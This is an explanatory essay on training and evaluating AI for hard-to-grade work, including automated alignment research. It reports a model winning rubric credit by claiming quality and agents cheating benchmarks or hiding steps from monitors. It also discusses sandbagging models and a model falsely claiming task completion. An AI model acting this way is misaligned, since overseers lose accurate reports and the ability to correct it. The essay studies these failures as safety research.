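In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a stronger model's answers to science questions and then with rubric-based RL. After 600 steps of RL, the judge gave full rubric credit to every answer in 41.2 per cent of the groups of eight. Much of this credit was undeserved. When the same judge regraded the suspicious answers under instructions not to reward mere claims of quality, the average score over all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Asked for a physics derivation, the model had received full marks for an answer that only stated that the derivation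 was there and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long. Another model's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.65.

The 41 per cent figure came from a single badly hacked run, so it isn't a normal rate for rubric judges. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found identical scores in 24.5 per cent of 32,653 groups of answers. In 95.5 per cent of these flat groups, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the usual cause was a rubric that all the answers satisfied. The judge was a very small model, and a better one might have found more differences.

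Identical scores are sometimes correct because the answers are equally good. Chen and colleagues therefore check whether the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they do, the method treats the rubric as the problem and trains the model to write one that scores them differently. The model is rewarded when the new rubric keeps the old order and widens the gap, so this training will reinforce any mistake in the old order.

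The signal also disappears when every attempt fails. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and a judge only marks them pass or fail, all G attempts in a group get the same mark with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that a model with a 10 per cent success rate has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight of its attempts. With a 1 per cent success rate, the chance is 92 per cent. RL therefore has the least to learn from when a model has an ability but almost never uses it.

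### Prompts and tools

The easiest way to draw out an unused ability is to ask for it. *RuACT* (2026) tested this on single rubric criteria during medical training of a 4-billion-parameter model. All eight answers met the criterion in 36 per cent of about 123,000 observations and none did in 25 per cent, so 61 per cent gave no signal. The researchers then took 100 cases in which no answer had met the criterion. Fresh answers to the ordinary prompt met it 1.1 per cent of the time, and general advice raised this only to 3.4 per cent. Naming the criterion in the prompt raised it to 91.3 per cent.

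This shows that the model could produce the missing content, but it may overstate the model's ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. Such a prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but couldn't give it a French–English dictionary. In the phone-ban review, "report the size of the effect" reminds the model to do something it may well be able to do, while "note that only four of the sixty studies could answer the question" does the hardest part of the review for it.

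Better tools can also help, though sometimes only modestly. In an online debate about unused ability, one participant noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark with little more than a command line, and 74 per cent with a fuller set-up.

Prompting needs no training examples, but someone still has to recognise which prompt gave the better review. The other methods need more judgement, because demonstrations have to be good enough to imitate and RL needs a score for every attempt.

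### Password-locked models

To compare these methods, researchers need models with a known ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of bugs in code.

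On tasks with long answers, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. On explaining bugs, the task closest to hard-to-measure work, demonstrations never brought performance up to its level with the password. The researchers think the model couldn't imitate those demonstrations well.

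RL required no demonstrations but far more scoring. One method had the model write 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained it on the best 64 from each round, so it needed 32,000 scored answers in total. This recovered most of the ability in programming and bug explanation. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward. Combining RL with mediocre demonstrations often reached good results in fewer steps than RL alone.

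Given these numbers, demonstrations look like the better choice for the foundation, which could get one excellent review much more easily than reliable verdicts on 32,000 drafts. But the locked models had learned the hidden skill shortly before the researchers hid it, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

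Later work has mostly confirmed that demonstrations are effective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team gave some copies of a 70-billion-parameter model a hidden ability, and another team had to find out which copies had it. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that, on a 24-billion-parameter model, its method did better with four demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning with sixteen. Both studies used tests with clear answers, so neither shows that training a model on one good strategy memo would bring out its ability to write others.

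### What demonstrations can pass on

Demonstrations may also teach a model to please the judge. In the science experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the stronger model that wrote the demonstrations had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The researchers suspect that some of its answers contained claims to have met the requirements, that the student copied these claims, and that RL then rewarded them. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2 per cent of the student's answers.

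They compared this with a method called *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answer, and the stronger model, which can see the rubric, provides its probabilities for each next word as a target. After the same kind of RL, the search flagged only 1.7 per cent of this student's answers. On a medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.673, compared with 0.607 for the one that started from demonstrations and 0.583 for RL alone.

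Picking better demonstrations didn't help much. The researchers had the stronger model write eight answers to each medical question, then trained one student on the four highest-scoring answers and another on the four lowest-scoring. After 300 steps of RL, the two students did about equally well. The scores came from the same judge that supplied the RL reward, so they may have been a poor guide to which answers were worth imitating.

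*RuACT* applies a similar idea without a stronger teacher. A copy of the model is given the criteria that no answer met, and the ordinary model learns to match its probabilities. This training happens only if an answer written with the criteria in view outscores all the ordinary ones, so that the model doesn't gain one quality by losing others. When every answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* generates finer ones to tell the answers apart. An independent judge found differences in quality between the answers in 71 per cent of such cases.

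With both changes, the model's average over four benchmarks rose to 59.1, compared with 56.5 after ordinary group-relative RL and 52.8 before training. Of the criteria that no answer had met at first, 42.9 per cent were met by at least one of eight answers written without hints, compared with 35.0 per cent after ordinary RL. More than half of these criteria remained unmet, so the model still left out a lot that it might have included if asked directly.

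### From gradable tasks to the rest

If nobody can judge a kind of work well, developers can train a model on work that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. Some plans for safety research depend on this carryover. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means that training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means that a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor ends up performing better than the supervisor.

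In the password experiments, training on mathematics problems of one difficulty level unlocked the model's ability at the others. Training on either programming or mathematics unlocked the other, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked model above Llama's own level, probably because the locked model couldn't reproduce all of Llama's mistakes. But the locked model often stayed far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this shortfall weakens safety evaluations that draw out a model's ability with demonstrations from its predecessor.

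Unlocking worked poorly when the demonstrations came from a subject that hadn't been part of the original locking. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that training on other tasks didn't restore the hidden ability. The successes may therefore have come more from one lock covering several subjects than from skill in one subject producing skill in another.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does without even the weak supervisor. It reports that training without human labels matched or exceeded training with human supervision on both crisp and fuzzy tasks, and could produce a general-purpose assistant. This is encouraging for work that people grade badly. But the comparison required fuzzy tasks with some accepted measure of success. Like the fuzzy tasks that Leike's team had labels for, these may not resemble the ones that matter.

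Some evidence also suggests that training on one kind of open-ended work improves performance on others. The model in *RuACT* that trained only on medical questions also improved on general tests of conversation and instruction following. But a model can grade these tasks, so the result is little evidence about work that model judges grade unreliably.

Developers would benefit most if RL on mathematics and code, which programs can check easily, also improved open-ended work. Whether it does depends partly on what this RL changes in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* cites evidence that a model with only pretraining can match or beat its RL-trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem. One interpretation is that RL mostly makes good answers more frequent on the tasks used in training. If so, there is little reason to expect it to improve open-ended work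 such as strategy memos.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) disputes that view. In its experiments, a weaker model's drafts led a stronger one to explore solutions it would otherwise have missed. But a check for rigour flagged 96.7 per cent of 239 correct answers as reward-hacked, so they are poor evidence of new mathematical ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations and RL can each draw out existing ability or create new ability. Good demonstrations may teach a model something it would never have produced, and RL that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

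None of these experiments trains a model on mathematics and code and then asks experts to judge its open-ended work, so they test the hope only indirectly. One participant in a forum debate about slop expected general habits, such as estimating how hard a question is before spending money on it, to carry over from checkable work to arbitrary questions. Another thought that better self-monitoring would greatly reduce slop in code but only slightly in conversation, where current training often rewards slop. METR's very uncertain estimate that test scores rose faster than maintainers' approval slightly supports the second view.

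### "Can't" and "doesn't"

Better prompts can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model writes a poor review and then a good one after a reasonable change to the request, it had the ability. If twenty prompts all fail, a twenty-first might still work. Repeated failures with the same prompt don't show that the ability is missing either. In the tests of rubric criteria, 64 further answers produced a success for only 21 per cent of the criteria that the first eight had missed, but naming the criterion usually worked.

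Training gives stronger evidence, but it can mislead in both directions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one may look identical in a model's behaviour, and that both may improve with more data. The password-locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to recover an ability they certainly had, so slow improvement doesn't show that a model lacked the skill. Fast improvement doesn't show that anyone had hidden the ability either, because some of the unlocked models in the study by Taylor and colleagues also improved after a demonstration. A model might also deliberately underperform during training, which would make a failure to improve even harder to interpret.

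One participant in the debate about unused ability proposed a rough upper limit on how well a model could do tasks outside its training. Evaluators would assume that, with better elicitation, the model could do messy work as well as it does the tasks RL trained it for. This is a sensible way to be cautious about a dangerous ability. A critic replied that it can't provide strong assurance, because evaluators don't know what they're missing.

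Two participants in the same debate disagreed about why models made certain mistakes when running a simulated vending business. One rarely saw such mistakes in coding, where developers have spent far more effort on tools and training, and he took this as a sign of unused ability. The other answered that operating a computer through its screen may be harder for models than writing code.

All these tests need somebody who can recognise success. If nobody can judge a review as a whole, the foundation could test one part of it. It could include a study with a serious flaw that an expert has confirmed among those to be reviewed, and check whether the model's review mentions the flaw. If it doesn't, the foundation could ask the model in a new session to assess that study alone, without hinting that anything is wrong. If the model finds the flaw this time, it had the ability but didn't use it in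 the review. If it misses the flaw again, the foundation still won't know whether the model can't find such flaws or needs a better prompt.

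## Alignment research as a hard-to-measure task

If the phone-ban review is wrong, the foundation supports a useless policy, which it can drop later. AI companies that hand alignment research to their own models would use similar documents to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy, and they might not be able to undo a mistake. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that such research could look convincing and be disastrously wrong even if no model tries to sabotage it.

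### The argument for undetected errors

They imagine a chain of models in which today's agents and human researchers study the next model and write an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The assessments also have to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the models they give a 1 per cent risk of scheming really are scheming.

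Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could fail because researchers wrongly think they have aligned a model. They set aside the cases where it fails because an early model is already scheming or because nobody finds a way to align the next one.

Alignment researchers can't directly test whether an advanced model would cause a catastrophe, because nobody can safely give it the chance. They have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or small models deliberately made misaligned. Judging how much the results reveal about the real model is a fuzzy task. Capabilities researchers face fewer such tasks because they can usually run a benchmark and see whether the model has improved.

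The next premise is that people often get such judgements wrong in consistent ways. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had little evidence for it. If human graders share a mistaken belief about some kind of alignment research, a model that learns from their grades will learn the mistake, and the same graders won't notice it when they review the model's work.

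Human research has this problem too, so Bowkis and colleagues also need to show that AI mistakes will be harder to catch than human ones. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. A model may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the researchers want to know. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to read, and may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow. If agents also design the metrics, one flawed metric can distort every later study that optimises against it.

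Alignment researchers can't rely on later failures to reveal their mistakes in time. Physicists didn't abandon the aether until after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905, but the delay did little harm. A mistaken safety assessment may come to light only after a company has deployed a misaligned model.

The claim that AI errors will be harder to catch is the least certain part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming in 29 per cent of samples to have finished an impossible coding task, but they acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. The best evidence that training can hide errors from reviewers is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators had only minutes to decide. Researchers can also get some feedback by trying their methods on weaker models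 that couldn't do much harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but doubt that methods that work on weaker models will keep working on models more capable than people.

### Five studies that share a flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each study behind it states its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If they all depend on one assumption, and the 10 per cent is the chance that it's false, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1, ten thousand times as high.

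Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and suppose the studies always find no scheming when the model is honest.

| Part of each study's 10% risk that all five share | Chance that all five clear a scheming model | Chance of scheming after five clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 1% |
| All of it | 0.1 | 9% |

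Even a small shared flaw raises the remaining risk a thousandfold. Five more studies would reduce the risk in the top row to about one in ten billion, but leave the risk in the middle row at 1 per cent. An automated laboratory could therefore produce hundreds of similar papers and add very little evidence.

Flaws can spread across studies because the agents share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because a whole field takes an assumption for granted. Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal the problem. Suppose each of three studies has a 50% chance of being misleading, and any two have a 25% chance of both being misleading, as they would if they were independent. The chance that all three are misleading could still be 25%, instead of the 12.5% expected if they were independent.

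Researchers could simplify the calculation by basing the assessment on a few key studies. But if an agent picks those studies, the researchers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Alignment work with a score

Some alignment problems already have benchmarks, and automated research has worked well on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten of these problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

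Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small open model with it, and send the model to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

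The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring the hardest one. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

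Chen and colleagues took several precautions against gaming:

- The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions.
- The researchers kept one further benchmark secret, and the operating system blocked access to its data. It showed whether the improvement carried over to a test that no agent had optimised for.
- A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
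- Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and couldn't revise it afterwards. Another monitor checked the description against the code.

They still found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, which exploits regressional Goodhart. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor and the agents were the same model and may have shared blind spots.

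On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The researchers then tried a leading method for each problem on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The methods also reduced the targeted behaviour in almost every condition of Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. This was a fairly clean test because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that using several different measures was an important protection against Goodharting.

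Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it.

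The trial is good evidence that agents can improve a model on well-chosen alignment measures without merely gaming them. But people had already done much of the hard-to-measure work by deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy and building tests for it.

### Research without a score

The same model did much worse without a benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Opus 4.8 on the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original paper's authors reviewed the result.

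The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The agents understood the questions and suggested approaches similar to the original authors'. They tried these approaches on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, then dismissed them and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

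The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This looks more like slop than successful Goodharting, because the agents could have their work graded but couldn't get it accepted. It's also mildly encouraging for oversight that the AI reviewers could recognise weak research even when the agents couldn't repair it.

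The reviewers read only two papers and knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's set-up probably didn't cause them. Blind peer review would have hidden who wrote the papers, but its judgments are noisy. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

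The agents working on the ten alignment problems could score one method, learn from the result and try another, which probably explains much of their better performance. For the open-ended papers, someone had to judge without a decisive metric whether a data set was good enough or an idea deserved another attempt.

The reviewers found these faults, so these weren't the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But the reviewers had spent months answering the same questions themselves. A company that wants AI systems to solve problems its own staff haven't solved won't have reviewers with that advantage.

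### Waiting for bad work to fail

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having the same difficulty. Businesses want AI systems to plan strategies, design products and look for cancer cures, so many people will work on how to evaluate such work. Some of their methods may help with alignment research.

One reader replied that businesses mostly don't need to solve this problem, because bad work eventually fails in use. Code written to cheat its tests doesn't work, and a company with an incompetent head of marketing will notice that it has no new customers. The reader imagined an owner giving an AI system $100,000 and promising to press its reward button if it turns the money into a billion dollars and a year of legal and accounting checks finds nothing wrong. The owner wouldn't have to understand any of the system's business decisions.

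But the reader exempted bridges and alignment research, where failure may come late and be catastrophic. With that exemption, the objection makes the outlook for alignment worse, because if companies can make a fortune from AI systems without learning to judge the systems' work when it is delivered, they have less reason to develop the methods that alignment researchers need.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. Training on results that take years to arrive is slow and provides few examples. The reader answered that people reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings, so a capable system might pursue a long-term goal without training on goals that take as long. Carlsmith and the reader didn't settle how far this applies to systems trained by RL.

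Another commenter thought that much work that is hard to check now becomes easier to check later. Six months after someone writes a strategy memo, some of its predictions have come true or failed, and developers could train models on these outcomes. An AI assistant could also ask to return to the subject in six weeks to see what worked.

This should help most with work that makes many predictions, because luck matters less over a hundred forecasts than over one strategy. But delayed grades may arrive after the developer has replaced the model. The same commenter pointed out that some questions aren't settled soon enough for a grade to be useful. Two years may not be enough to tell whether an alignment research programme was sound, and experts may still disagree then.

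### What commercial pressure will fix

Customers already complain about AI systems that oversell their work, so companies have good reason to fix the problems they can measure. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects companies to get models to follow instructions on fairly short tasks with checkable results. If companies fail at this, their models will be less useful, which should also delay very dangerous ones.

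Commercial pressure is much weaker in other areas. A scheming model that waits for its chance looks as good to customers as an honest one, and perhaps better. Companies also gain little in the short run from good judgement on questions that nobody will ever settle, or from alignment research that doesn't make their products more productive. They may find it easier to train on checkable work and hope that the skill transfers than to pay for better grading of work that is hard to check. They might even discourage good judgement in some cases, since an honest and well-informed model could tell employees that the company is being reckless.

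Redwood Research thinks commercial incentives will get a reasonable fraction of the work done, but leaves open whether methods developed for customers will extend to the hardest tasks. Carlsmith adds that companies may automate AI capabilities research, which has convenient benchmarks, well before they automate other sciences. By the time companies learn to evaluate difficult work in biology or physics, alignment researchers may have lost most of the time they needed.

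### Could Goodharting slow everything down?

These worries depend on AI capabilities continuing to improve quickly. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research wouldn't rapidly produce superintelligence across all fields, because AI systems that improve themselves against benchmarks would Goodhart them. Their scores would rise faster than their abilities outside the laboratory.

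Reed claims that models get good at what they can practise. Programmers have left a vast amount of code for models to learn from, but most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion because there is plenty of advice online, but Reed finds that it doesn't play very well. Learning faster from examples won't help if there are no examples of people doing the job.

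Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve this. Building a good simulation of a job requires knowing what success looks like, and some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until they choose. AI systems would therefore need slow, expensive practice in the real economy. Reed also considers whether automated researchers could invent a method for learning almost instantly on the job, but he answers that they would need varied real problems to find out which method works.

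Reed admits that some of his claims are "bombastic", and he relies heavily on the view that RL doesn't generalise well. Chen and colleagues found that optimising several benchmarks improved behaviour on others, which is slight evidence against the strongest version of that view. But they studied fairly narrow behaviours in small models, which is very different from running a company.

If Reed is right, alignment researchers have more time, but they still lack a good way to grade their work. A company can learn from deployment whether its drone or sales plan works, but it can't safely learn that way whether a powerful model would seize control if it had the chance. Coding and AI research have good feedback by Reed's own account, so models could become very capable at both while their judgement about safety remains poor.

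### Debate and decomposition

Researchers could try to grade work more accurately when it is delivered, instead of waiting for better feedback. Most proposals for scalable oversight break a hard judgement into easier ones. In *decomposition*, people or models answer the smaller questions and combine the answers. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite conclusions until the disagreement depends on a point that a judge can settle. A judge of the phone-ban review might only have to decide whether the pupils in one disputed study were comparable at the start.

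Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a problem is broken into smaller questions, some of those questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much researchers can learn about the next large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one. Breaking up the problem can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

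The other obstacle is combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a logical argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence. In the example with five studies, judges could evaluate every study correctly and still get the total risk wrong by a factor of thousands if they didn't check whether the studies shared a flaw.

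Carlsmith also doubts that these methods will work on the hardest material. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. Even if the work were split into small tasks and AI debaters helped, they would probably do badly. But he points out that researchers only need to start with AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and judging those should be considerably easier than judging superhuman work.

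He proposes automating *empirical* alignment research first, because experiments provide some check on it. Companies could then use the automated research to run huge numbers of tests on debate, decomposition and other forms of oversight. They could use the best forms of oversight to evaluate *conceptual* research, such as threat models and overall strategies, where people can do little except think and argue.

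The ten alignment problems support the idea that some empirical work is ready for automation, but the two rejected papers suggest that much of it isn't. The agents that wrote them were also doing empirical research, but without a fixed metric they chose poor data and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. Carlsmith expects empirical research to involve this kind of judgement, and thinks people have a decent record of evaluating it in other sciences. Companies may therefore need expert reviewers for longer than the benchmark results suggest.

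### Tests with known answers

Researchers need difficult questions with known good answers to test whether an oversight method works. Past research is one source. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) suggests withholding everything published after 2020 from a model and seeing whether it can discover the main results of the next few years. Developers could also check whether the model's forecasts are better than people's.

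The test is part of a plan to train AI systems to seek the truth. Graders would ask agents questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, and reward them for updating on evidence and noticing important uncertainties. For example, they might ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment instead of whether guns should be legal. A company could later ask several of these agents whether to deploy a model, and let them spend the equivalent of many months researching and debating the answer.

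Clymer only wants the advice to lead to better conclusions than people would reach without it. The plan requires agents that sincerely try to do their work, and Clymer accepts that developers would have to establish this separately. An agent could still Goodhart the grade by learning to list uncertainties without caring which of them matter.

One critic in the discussion thought that an agent shouldn't be able to tell whether it was doing original research or working on a problem that people could already grade. Hiding the difference might mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent became useless for many kinds of research. Another critic expected most AI systems to fall somewhere between sincere and conniving, with unstable aims that a group of them couldn't correct. Clymer replied that human institutions also consist of people with messy motives, yet often correct themselves over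 time. The critic wasn't reassured, because people know far more about how human aims drift than about how AI aims might.

Testing models on unpublished research avoids some of the problems of withholding data. Kirgis and colleagues did this for open-ended machine-learning questions, and Redwood Research suggests doing the same for conceptual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study dangers from advanced AI, have unpublished conceptual research. Experts could check whether a model reproduces or improves on the findings, but they would have to avoid marking down a good answer just because it differed from their own.

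Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing debate and other oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would grade the work with a method's help, and comparing their grades with the experts' would show how much it helped. The researchers propose a separate exercise in which one team uses an agent to plant errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would directly measure how often convincing mistakes get past review, which is the main number missing from the researchers' argument.

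Redwood Research would also vary the quality of the grading during training. Researchers could train models under weak, medium and strong oversight, then evaluate them all with a better grader than any used in training. If quality falls steeply as oversight weakens, researchers should expect trouble on tasks that nobody can check, but if it barely falls, they have some reason to hope that the models will do well on those tasks too. Gao and colleagues similarly compared small reward models with a larger one, but here the better grader may be a team of people, who could need months or years to judge a long conceptual project.

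### When to defer

A company might eventually stop checking most of its AI systems' work. In an essay, Redwood Research calls this *deferring* to the AI systems, which would then do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors and make most strategic decisions. Redwood considers this very risky, but perhaps the best option for a company that is short of time and can't slow down.

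For this to go well, the models must not be scheming, must have sound judgement where nothing corrects their mistakes, and must apply themselves about as well as conscientious human experts would to work that nobody can check. They would have to keep this up through the equivalent of decades of human work. The models Greenblatt described, which seemed to barely try on very hard-to-check tasks, wouldn't meet these conditions.

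If the models are good enough at the start, even if imperfect, they can use their time to improve the judgement and alignment of the next generation, which can do the same for the one after. Redwood Research estimates a chance of more than 90 per cent that well-prepared models could manage the risks with a lead of only about a month over less careful developers. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out the chance that the company prepares the models badly.

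The essay recommends deferring to models only slightly more capable than necessary, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. A company could also defer on only some tasks, for instance by letting AI systems design and run experiments while people keep making the strategic decisions.

Redwood Research argues that strong disagreement among human experts about how to handle AI risk doesn't necessarily put the required judgement out of reach. A company relying on human researchers would have the same problem, it says, and many thoughtful people who disagree with each other would probably manage well enough. On this view, as on Clymer's, the models have to do better than the available alternative, so a desperate company might defer to models it doesn't fully trust.

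Redwood Research is very unsure how anyone would estimate the chance of success. It relies mainly on tests of behaviour and assumes that developers have separately ruled out that models scheme or behave differently when they recognise a test. If that assumption is false, most of the tests could be misleading at the same time.
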